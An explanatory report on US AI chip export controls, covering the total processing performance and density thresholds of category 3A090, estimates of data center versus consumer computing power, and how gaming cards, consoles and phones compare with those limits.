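# How far AI chip controls would reach into consumer devices and gaming hardware

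## AI chips, performance measures and the kinds of control

AI chip controls are rules about who may buy, move or run the processors that companies use to train and operate artificial intelligence. The United States began the current system in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS widened the rules a year later and has revised them repeatedly since. Some lawmakers and researchers want to go further, with location verification for chips, registers of computing clusters, or a treaty that limits AI computing.

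Regulators target chips because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the usual argument that computing hardware is detectable (large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity), excludable (a government can refuse an export license) and quantifiable (its operations can be counted).

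The chips that train chatbots descend from graphics cards for video games, Nvidia still sells both, and many new phones and laptops contain a small AI accelerator. Whether a rule aimed at data centers would also cover gaming PCs depends largely on how the rule measures a chip.

### What the chips do

Engineers first built the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw 2D and 3D images, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) traces its move from gaming into other highly parallel work. Drawing a frame means doing the same small calculation for millions of points at once, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units working side by side, while an ordinary processor has a few fast ones. Neural networks need much the same kind of hardware because nearly all of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers. The basic step, called multiply-accumulate, is to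 multiply two numbers and add a third.

A neural processing unit, or NPU, leaves out a GPU's graphics hardware but keeps the circuits for multiply-accumulate operations. It uses little power, so a phone can transcribe speech or blur a video background without draining its battery.

### Speed, memory and links

Training builds an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Calculation speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

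During inference, a model typically has to read all of its parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, fills 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. It can therefore read the whole model about 48 times a second, which limits a single user to roughly 48 tokens a second without further optimization.

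Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, the GeForce RTX 5090, reads memory at 1.792 terabytes per second but has only 32 gigabytes of it, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. The same 70-billion-parameter model does not fit, because it takes 35 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. An old Apple laptop with an M1 Max chip and 64 gigabytes of memory can hold it, though the laptop calculates far more slowly than the card. Apple uses unified memory, one pool that the main and graphics processors share, and *AI PC vendors gotta have their TOPS* (2024) attributes the chip's surprising competence with language models to its memory speed of 400 gigabytes per second. At that speed the laptop would generate about 11 tokens a second, which is slow but readable.

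Links between chips matter once a model or a training run outgrows a single chip. H100s exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, at 900 gigabytes per second. A gaming card has to use the PCIe slot on the motherboard, which carries 128 gigabytes per second in its current version. IFP cites an Nvidia test of H200 chips, which are closely related to the H100, in which the share of processing capacity in use fell by a factor of 3.5 when the group grew from 8 chips to 64 over poor links. That test covered inference on a very large model, and IFP adds that most training does not need such big, tightly linked groups. I think weak links make clusters less efficient but don't prevent people from building them.

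### From TOPS to total processing performance

Chip makers advertise speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm (2024), which makes phone processors, notes that the quoted figure generally assumes the chip's peak clock frequency, which drains the battery faster and produces more heat. The figure also means little unless the maker states the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store numbers with a fractional part in 16, 8 and 4 bits, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but increases rounding error. Qualcomm (2025) estimates that going from FP16 to INT8 can double the speed of inference.

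Makers can also raise a chip's advertised speed by counting sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero. The advertised speed often assumes that this halves the work. Engineers call the figure without that assumption "dense".

BIS needed a measure that such choices could not distort, and settled on total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in export category 3A090, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints it:

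TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The performance formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Only dense figures count. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result applies. If it has several processing units, their results are added together.

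Nvidia's specifications list the H100 at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, about 989, which equals 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,824. FP8 gives almost the same result, because the chip does twice as many operations on half as many bits. The 64-bit format gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288, and the rule uses the higher number. The H100's TPP is thus more than three times the 4,800 that triggers the strictest chip category.

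By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 is further behind the H100 than Nvidia's marketing figures suggest. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS" and the H100 at 3,958 TOPS in INT8, a ratio of 85%. But the gaming card's figure counts 4-bit operations with sparsity. Halving it to remove the effect of sparsity and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 6,700, or 42% of the H100's. The RTX 5090D, the slower version for China, provides a check on this conversion, because its 2,375 AI TOPS become a TPP of 4,750, just under the limit that Nvidia designed it to meet.

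Apple's chips have much lower TPPs. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* measured the graphics processor of the A19, an iPhone chip, at about 7.5 trillion FP16 operations per second and estimated about 70 trillion for the M5 Max, a high-end laptop chip. Multiplying by 16 gives TPPs of 120 and 1,120. These are too low because the rule also counts the NPU on the same chip. The difference can be large for a phone, where an NPU with 40 dense TOPS in INT8 would add 320, more than twice the A19 graphics processor's 120.

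| Chip | Sold in | TPP | Memory | Route to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Data center servers | about 15,824 | 80 GB, 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | about 6,700 | 32 GB, 1,792 GB/s | PCIe slot, 128 GB/s |
| Apple M5 Max | Laptops | about 1,120, graphics processor only | Shared with the main processor | Ordinary cables and networks |
| Apple A19 | Phones | about 120, graphics processor only | Shared with the main processor | Wireless networks |

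BIS pairs TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters (counting only silicon with modern non-planar transistors). A chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 10 if it covers 200 square millimeters and 2.5 if it covers 800. BIS added the measure in 2023 to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips to match one restricted chip, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

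Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million in January 2026. The conversion depends on which performance measure is used. By IFP's figures, Nvidia's GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4. It equals 2.5 H100s on FP8 speed but 3.8 on TPP, which uses the FP4 result. IFP considers TPP misleading across chip generations because its industry contacts reported in late 2025 that AI companies were not yet getting the extra FP4 speed in training.

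TPP also leaves out memory and links. The H200 has the same logic die and TPP as the H100 but 40% more memory bandwidth, and Nvidia reports up to double the inference performance on some models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has begun to account for this by capping memory bandwidth as well as TPP in a rule on sales of the H200 and similar chips to China.

### Licensing, location checks and registers

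Export licensing by performance threshold is the only one of these controls that is firmly in US law. Category 3A090 covers the chips and 4A090 the computers that contain them. The duty falls on the exporter, which here includes anyone who ships a listed chip abroad, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new owner within a foreign country. Whether they need a license depends on the chip and the destination. Under a rule BIS issued in January 2025, a chip factory or packaging firm that exports an advanced chip must presume it is a restricted data center product unless an approved designer attests to its performance or its transistor count is low enough. Someone who buys a graphics card in a shop in Ohio and keeps it there has no duties under these rules. Category 3A090 is also less strict for chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and much of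 the treatment of gaming cards depends on that clause.

Export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after the sale and catch shipments diverted through third countries, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no means of doing either. Location verification would provide a way to do both. In its most technical form, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply after one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. Data center inspections or signed company statements could serve the same purpose with less engineering.

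No US statute required any of this as of mid-November 2026. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, was then a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that attaches the requirement to exported products. In practice, the chip maker would have to build in any signaling mechanism, the exporter would have to make sure that a shipment carried one, and the foreign data center would have to admit the auditors.

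Registers of computing clusters put the duty on whoever owns or runs the machines. The United States briefly had something close to one under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set reporting requirements for cloud companies hosting clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold equals roughly 50,000 H100s counting FP8 operations, or 100,000 counting FP16, so no household came near it.

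The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried another way to control large clusters in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licenses to export advanced chips to any country and judged applications partly by the quantity of computing power. The Commerce Department later announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026).

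International registers have only been proposed. Under a treaty, governments would have to make declarations to each other, and would pass that duty on to owners through national law. One proposal defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips, equivalent to at least 16 H100s, that its owner must register and submit to monitoring. That threshold is thousands of times lower than the American reporting threshold, low enough that owners other than data centers might reach it.

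### How a rule could reach a consumer product

The plainest way for controls to reach consumer hardware is through their wording. A performance limit can cover a gaming card without regulators deciding that gamers are a security risk. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) recounts that Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded the TPP limit of 4,800 by about 10%, and that the company made a slower RTX 4090D that it could sell in China.

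A rule can also affect consumers through price and supply without covering anything they own. Buyers who cannot get data center chips may compete for gaming cards instead. A chipmaker that has to add location checks to a design it also uses in consumer products may pass on the cost.

The slowest way for a rule to reach consumer devices is for chips to improve until they cross a fixed threshold. The top gaming card's TPP rose from about 5,300 to 6,700 in a single generation. Counting only graphics processors, the M5 Max's performance would have to double a little more than twice to reach 4,800, and the A19's would have to double more than five times. Both are somewhat closer if their NPUs are counted. How much of the consumer market a rule eventually covers therefore depends on how fast ordinary hardware improves and whether the threshold is raised.

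## Counting the hardware: how computing power is split between phones, laptops, gaming cards and data centers

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold data center AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to a detailed public count by Epoch AI. The world's phones, PCs, gaming cards and consoles together have the raw speed of between 7 million and 72 million H100s. The range is wide because it comes from a rough calculation using assumed numbers of devices and assumed speeds. Much less of this consumer computing power would be usable for demanding AI work, because phones overheat, owners need their devices, and home internet connections are slow.

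### The data center stock

The 20 million figure appears in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). It is well above the 15 million Epoch announced in January, mostly because the January count stopped at the latest financial reports, which for Nvidia ran only to October 2025.

Some of those chips were not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks. The real lag may be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships to a server maker, before the cloud company receives anything. The consumer estimate below covers devices in use, so 16 million is the fairer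 comparison.

The total has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects its latest findings, reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. The total can also be estimated from sales growth. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, another 33 million would be sold in 2026, for a similar total of 53 million. Because both totals are extrapolations, the end of 2025 remains the better date for a comparison.

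### How Epoch derives the count

Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch estimates sales from revenue. It starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from data center computing, which totaled $111 billion for February to October 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

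Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 541,000 B300s, then its newest data center GPU, in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, they come to $23.3 billion. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so those chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents. The price is the least certain input. Epoch puts it between $38,000 and $49,000 per chip, by adding 10 to 20% to its estimate for the B200, the previous model. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip, but as part of complete server racks. A 10% error in the price produces roughly a 10% error in the number of chips.

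Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a good check on Epoch AI's estimates. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell count is therefore about 15% too low, and this error matters more than the Hopper one because each Blackwell chip is much faster. Correcting both would add roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the 16 million sold by that date. Epoch suggests several causes, including cheaper Blackwell variants, which would mean Nvidia sold more chips for the same revenue.

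An older, simpler Epoch estimate provides another test of the method. It counted every Nvidia AI chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100, and came to roughly 3 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to mid-2024. The Nvidia entries in the newer dataset add up to about 2.6 million for the same period, which is reassuringly close for a count built almost entirely on inference.

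Sales by the other companies are harder to estimate. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue and the price from production costs. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on one company disclosure and on what is known about large Amazon data centers. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two. Confidence is highest for Nvidia and lowest for Amazon. The intervals also vary a lot by chip, from 461,000 to 638,000 units for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, but from 24,000 to 78,000 for Google's new TPU v7.

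The split of hardware changes considerably when it is measured in H100-equivalents instead of chips. Google took delivery of about 416,000 TPU v5e chips in the first quarter of 2024, not far behind Nvidia's 551,000 H100s and H200s. But the TPU v5e is a small chip, and Epoch AI counts Google's batch as only 83,000 H100-equivalents. Unit counts are far more misleading for phones, because billions of them each contribute very little computing power.

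Epoch AI's count leaves out everything a consumer is likely to own. It excludes the chips Nvidia sells for self-driving cars and Nvidia's gaming GPUs, though Epoch notes that some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs. It also counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center card, as zero, and does not subtract retired chips. These choices make sense for tracking the AI industry, which does nearly all its work on data center chips, but phones and gaming PCs need a separate estimate.

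### A matching estimate for consumer hardware

Epoch's unit, the H100-equivalent, also works for consumer devices. A device's H100-equivalent is its dense 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. If only a chip's 16-bit speed is published, its 8-bit speed can be estimated by assuming that halving the bit length doubles the speed. This assumption is generous to some consumer chips, which may not have fast 8-bit arithmetic.

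By this measure, the RTX 5090 performs about 840 trillion operations per second, so 2.4 of them equal one H100. Counting only graphics processors, matching an H100 takes about 14 laptops with Apple's M5 Max chip or about 130 iPhones with the A19. Adding an NPU that does 40 trillion operations per second to each phone's total would reduce the number of iPhones to about 36.

At those ratios, the 16 million H100-equivalents running in data centers at the end of 2025 equal about 38 million RTX 5090s, 226 million M5 Max laptops or 2.1 billion A19 iPhones. None of these products has sold that many units. But the world has several billion phones, most of them slower than an A19 iPhone, and hundreds of millions of gaming cards and consoles, most slower than an RTX 5090. Whether their combined computing power exceeds that of the data centers depends on how much slower they are.

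The table below gives rough estimates. The device counts and average speeds are round assumptions meant to bracket the true values, not taken from a shipment tracker or survey. Each low estimate is the smaller device count times the lower speed, divided by 1,979 trillion, and each high estimate uses the larger values in the same formula.

| Type of device | Assumed number in use | Assumed average speed (trillion dense 8-bit operations per second) | Low case (H100-equivalents) | High case (H100-equivalents) |
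|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 4 to 5 billion | 2 to 15 | 4.0 million | 37.9 million |
| PCs, without separate graphics cards | 1 to 1.5 billion | 2 to 15 | 1.0 million | 11.4 million |
| Separate graphics processors in desktops and laptops | 150 to 300 million | 25 to 120 | 1.9 million | 18.2 million |
| Game consoles | 100 to 200 million | 10 to 40 | 0.5 million | 4.0 million |
| Total | 5.3 to 7 billion | | about 7 million | about 72 million |

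The high case for phones assumes that the average phone in the world is as fast as the A19's graphics processor. A new high-end phone easily exceeds that speed if its NPU is included, but most phones in use are older or cheaper, and many have little or no dedicated AI hardware. The low case assumes that phones in general are like these. For graphics cards, the high case assumes that the average card has about a seventh of the RTX 5090's speed, and the low case allows for old cards without special circuits for AI arithmetic. For consoles, the upper speed comes from the PlayStation 5, which Sony rates at 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or about 41 trillion at 8 bits if speed doubles each time the bit length is halved.

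Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the assumed speeds, which vary by a factor of 7.5, while the assumed number of phones varies by only a quarter. Better data could narrow the range. Shipment trackers report how many phones, PCs and graphics cards companies sell, and Steam, the largest PC game store, surveys its users' hardware every month. Neither source is enough alone, because shipment figures don't show which devices people still use, and Steam's survey gives each card's share among participating gamers, not the number of cards worldwide.

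The split among device types is more robust than the total. In both cases graphics cards hold about a quarter of consumer computing power, despite being only 3% or 4% of the devices. A government that wanted to control consumer computing power could therefore ignore most phones and laptops at first and still reach a large part of it.

Gaming cards bring in a small share of Nvidia's revenue but can still make up a considerable share of the raw computing power it ships, because gamers pay much less than data centers for each unit of raw speed. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reported that data centers brought in $89.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue, or 92%, in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, or about $4,800 per H100-equivalent, while the B300 costs about $17,000 per H100-equivalent at Epoch's price. The extra money mostly buys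 data center customers memory and fast links, neither of which the H100-equivalent includes.

### Why the raw total misleads

Almost nobody who works with AI hardware would accept this estimate as a measure of what consumer devices could do. Taken at face value, it means that consumers own between a third and four fifths of the world's AI computing power, alongside the 16 million H100-equivalents running in data centers.

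Number formats account for part of the gap. The table already removes the largest distortion, advertised speeds that count 4-bit operations or skipped multiplications by zero, but 8-bit speeds still aren't directly comparable across chips. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because leading AI companies now use them widely for both training and inference. This is practical on data center chips because they support an 8-bit format that can represent fractions. Many NPUs handle mainly 8-bit whole numbers, which work well for running a finished model but poorly for training one. A device that has to use 16-bit arithmetic instead loses at least half of its rated speed.

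The RTX 5090 has 53% of the H100's memory bandwidth, slightly more than its share of the H100's calculation speed. Its main limitation is memory capacity, and phones are much more limited in this respect. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 16 billion parameters at half a byte each, and in practice far fewer, because the operating system and other apps also need room. Very large models have to be split across many devices, which must exchange data for every word they produce.

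*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses an index that compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as calculation speed. Using that index, Epoch AI found that data centers' capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents therefore understate how quickly data centers are improving at inference, and comparisons in that unit overstate the relative capacity of consumer hardware by more each year.

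Consumer devices are also available for less of the time than data center chips, which can run day and night. A phone can do heavy work for someone else only while it is charging, connected to Wi-Fi and not in use. It also has no fan, so heat slows it down after a few minutes at peak speed. Gaming PCs and consoles handle sustained work much better, but they are often switched off, and the owner pays for the electricity.

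A second rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that devices are free and plugged in for 4 to 8 hours a day, that phones and ordinary PCs can sustain 25% to 50% of their peak speed, and that gaming cards and consoles can sustain 50% to 75%. The low case also halves the result to account for the number format. Averaged over a day, phones and ordinary PCs then keep between 1/48 and 1/6 of their raw speed, and cards and consoles keep between 1/24 and 1/4.

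| | Raw speed (H100-equivalents) | After the discounts (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and ordinary PCs | 5 to 49 million | 0.1 to 8.2 million |
| Graphics cards and consoles | 2.4 to 22 million | 0.1 to 5.6 million |
| Total | 7 to 72 million | 0.2 to 14 million |
| Consumer share, against 16 million running in data centers | 32% to 82% | 1% to 46% |

The discounted range is wider than the raw one because the uncertain factors are multiplied together. The extremes are unlikely, since each requires all the guesses to be wrong in the same direction. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the combined total. Data centers don't reach their peak speed either, so discounting them similarly would raise the consumer share somewhat.

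Even a tenth assumes that every owner on Earth agrees to take part. If 1% did, the high case would supply about 140,000 H100-equivalents. The largest single data center had 100,000 in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Plan A, one of the proposals for international limits on AI, estimates that 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers could train one frontier model. That would require hundreds of millions of people to volunteer their devices or have them hacked.

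The calculation still leaves out the links between devices, because their effect depends on the task. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second moves 12.5 megabytes per second. An H100 server's network ports typically carry 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, 4,000 times as fast, and NVLink inside the server is 72,000 times as fast. Sending the 70 gigabytes of Llama 2 70B takes less than a tenth of a second over NVLink and more than an hour and a half over the home connection.

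Slow connections between devices don't matter when each device runs a small model on its own. Millions of gaming PCs can answer their owners' questions at the same time without using a connection at all. Conventional training requires chips to exchange updates constantly, and over home connections they would spend nearly all their time waiting. Researchers have developed methods that exchange updates far less often and have tested them over the internet, so the slowdown is smaller than the ratio of connection speeds alone would suggest. Still, no single adjustment for slow connections would fit both uses, so any figure for consumer computing power has to be tied to a particular use.

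### How fast the two stocks grow

The data center stock is growing so fast that the present split will not last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's estimate of average growth since 2022 is higher, at 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1).

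There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips as of its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026. Google's chips show no slowdown. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power grew more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. Those third-quarter shipments equal more than 25% of the low estimate for the computing power of all consumer hardware worldwide.

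The total speed of consumer devices rises mainly as people replace old devices with faster ones, since most people who want a phone already have one. The RTX 5090 came out a little over two years after the RTX 4090, and the gain in speed between them works out to about 11% a year. Phones and laptops may be gaining faster now because makers have been adding NPUs to devices that had none.

If owners replace a quarter of their devices each year, and each new device is three times as fast as the one it replaces, their combined computing power grows by 50% a year (0.75 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5). To keep up with data centers, whose computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, each year's new devices would have to be about seven times as fast as the ones they replace, and phones and graphics cards have never improved that quickly.

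On these numbers, data centers would overtake consumer devices by the end of 2028 even in the high case for consumer hardware. The consumer stock would grow from 72 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 240 million at the end of 2028, while the data center stock would grow from 20 million to more than 300 million. In the low case, data centers were already ahead.

Data center growth might not continue at this rate. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI hardware and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy, and that continued growth at this rate would require an economic transformation. But growth would have to slow very sharply to fall to the pace of consumer replacement. Even if companies spent the same amount each year, total data center computing power would still grow, because new chips do more for the same price.

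Fast growth also means that a rule on new chips would soon cover most of the stock. When a stock grows to 2.5 times its size each year, chips from the past year make up about 60% of it and chips from the past two years about 84%. A requirement to build location verification into new data center chips would therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power within about a year. A similar requirement for phones and gaming cards would take several years to reach most devices, and old cards would keep working in the meantime. This is a strong practical reason, separate from privacy concerns, to aim such rules at data centers.

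### Who owns the hardware

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Meta had about 10% of the world total.

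Owners are not always users, because four of the five companies rent out a large part of what they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power the leading AI developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
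| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million running. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems that choose posts and ads, and many other uses. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a much larger share within a few years, because their computing power has been growing faster than the world's. Data center computing power is becoming more concentrated by both measures.

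AI computing power is also concentrated geographically. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. The Bogaart estimate uses customs records and includes chips made in China, while Epoch's leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch doubts that smuggling changes the overall balance, since closing the gap would take millions of chips.

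A rule addressed to five companies would cover about 71% of the world's AI computing power. Those companies already have lawyers, keep inventories and house their hardware in a small number of very large buildings. They own about 14 million H100-equivalents, which is equal to nearly 2 billion A19 iPhones. To cover the same share of consumer computing power, a register would have to reach at least hundreds of millions of people. Gaming cards would be the natural place to start, but on the estimate above they hold only about a quarter of the consumer total, and covering the rest would mean registering billions of phones and laptops.

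A few companies design nearly all graphics cards, and Apple, Google and Microsoft supply the operating systems for most phones and PCs. A government could put requirements on these companies without contacting device owners, as export rules already do with Nvidia. Broad consumer controls would therefore be easier to impose than one might expect from the number of owners, though people would still notice if an update added limits to their phone or graphics card.

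## Testing US export thresholds against consumer products

Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are fast enough that US export controls apply to them even though they are gaming cards. Phones, laptops and consoles are much slower. But several cheaper cards and at least one console match chips that the United States restricts when they are sold for data centers. The rules exempt these products only because they are not designed or marketed for data centers.

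### The limits in category 3A090

The present limits date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with two simpler paragraphs. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers those a step below. Both combine TPP with performance density, and how they apply to a chip depends on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers.

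| TPP | Performance density | Data center chip | Consumer chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | 3A090.a, but a license exception is available |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Outside 3A090 |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
| Anything lower | | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the data center marketing test alone can decide a chip's classification. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 8 falls in the strictest category if it is a server product, and in neither paragraph if it is a gaming product. At 4,800 and above, a chip is in the strictest category however it is marketed, but marketing still affects how easily a company can export it.

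A gaming card above the threshold qualifies for a license exception, which lets the exporter ship without a license if it meets certain conditions. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the exporter must notify BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS can then allow the sale or require a license application. A companion exception for less sensitive countries requires no notice. Data center chips in paragraph .a cannot use either exception. In principle, Nvidia could have tried to keep selling the RTX 4090 in China by giving notice, but it chose to make slower versions of its top cards that need neither notice nor a license.

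A chip outside 3A090 is still subject to export rules. Most modern processors go into a lower category, 3A991, which mainly restricts sales to a few heavily sanctioned countries. For a gaming card, the practical difference between the two categories is whether a distributor can ship it to China like any other computer part.

The license requirement depends on where the buyer is based as well as where the chips are going. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it covers subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries wherever those subsidiaries operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A seller therefore needs a license or an exception to sell RTX 5090s to the Frankfurt office of a Chinese company, but not to sell one to a gamer in Frankfurt. A shop that sells cards one at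 a time has little chance of telling these buyers apart.

### Nine products measured against the limits

The figures below come from makers' published specifications, with sparsity removed. The RTX 5080's advertised speed, like the RTX 5090's, counts 4-bit operations, so its 1,801 AI TOPS become 1,801 ÷ 2 × 4 = 3,602. Nvidia advertises RTX 40 series speeds in 8-bit operations, so the RTX 4090's 1,321 TOPS become 1,321 ÷ 2 × 8 = 5,284. AMD also counts 4-bit operations with sparsity for its Radeon RX 9070 XT. Sony rates the machine-learning hardware in its PlayStation 5 Pro at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Intel's 180 TOPS for its best 2026 laptop chip already combines the graphics processor, the NPU and the main processor.

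| Product | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result today | Result if sold for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 | 3A090.a, exception available | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 3A090.a, exception available | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 7.7 | 1,008 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 9.5 | 960 | Outside | 3A090.a |
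| AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT | about 3,110 | 8.7 | 640 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| Sony PlayStation 5 Pro | about 2,400 | about 8.6 | 576 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 388H (laptops) | about 1,440 | | 154 | Outside | Outside |
| Apple M3 Ultra (Mac Studio) | about 900, graphics only | | 819 | Outside | Outside |
| Apple A19 (iPhone) | about 440, assuming a 40-TOPS NPU | | 68 | Outside | Outside |

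The RTX 4090 D is 2% below the limit by design. BIS calculates performance from theoretical peak speed at the rated clock, but gaming cards often run somewhat faster. Raising a 4090 D's clock by 2% would make it perform like a controlled chip without making it subject to the controls. The card is about 11% slower than the RTX 4090, a difference too small to matter much for training a model.

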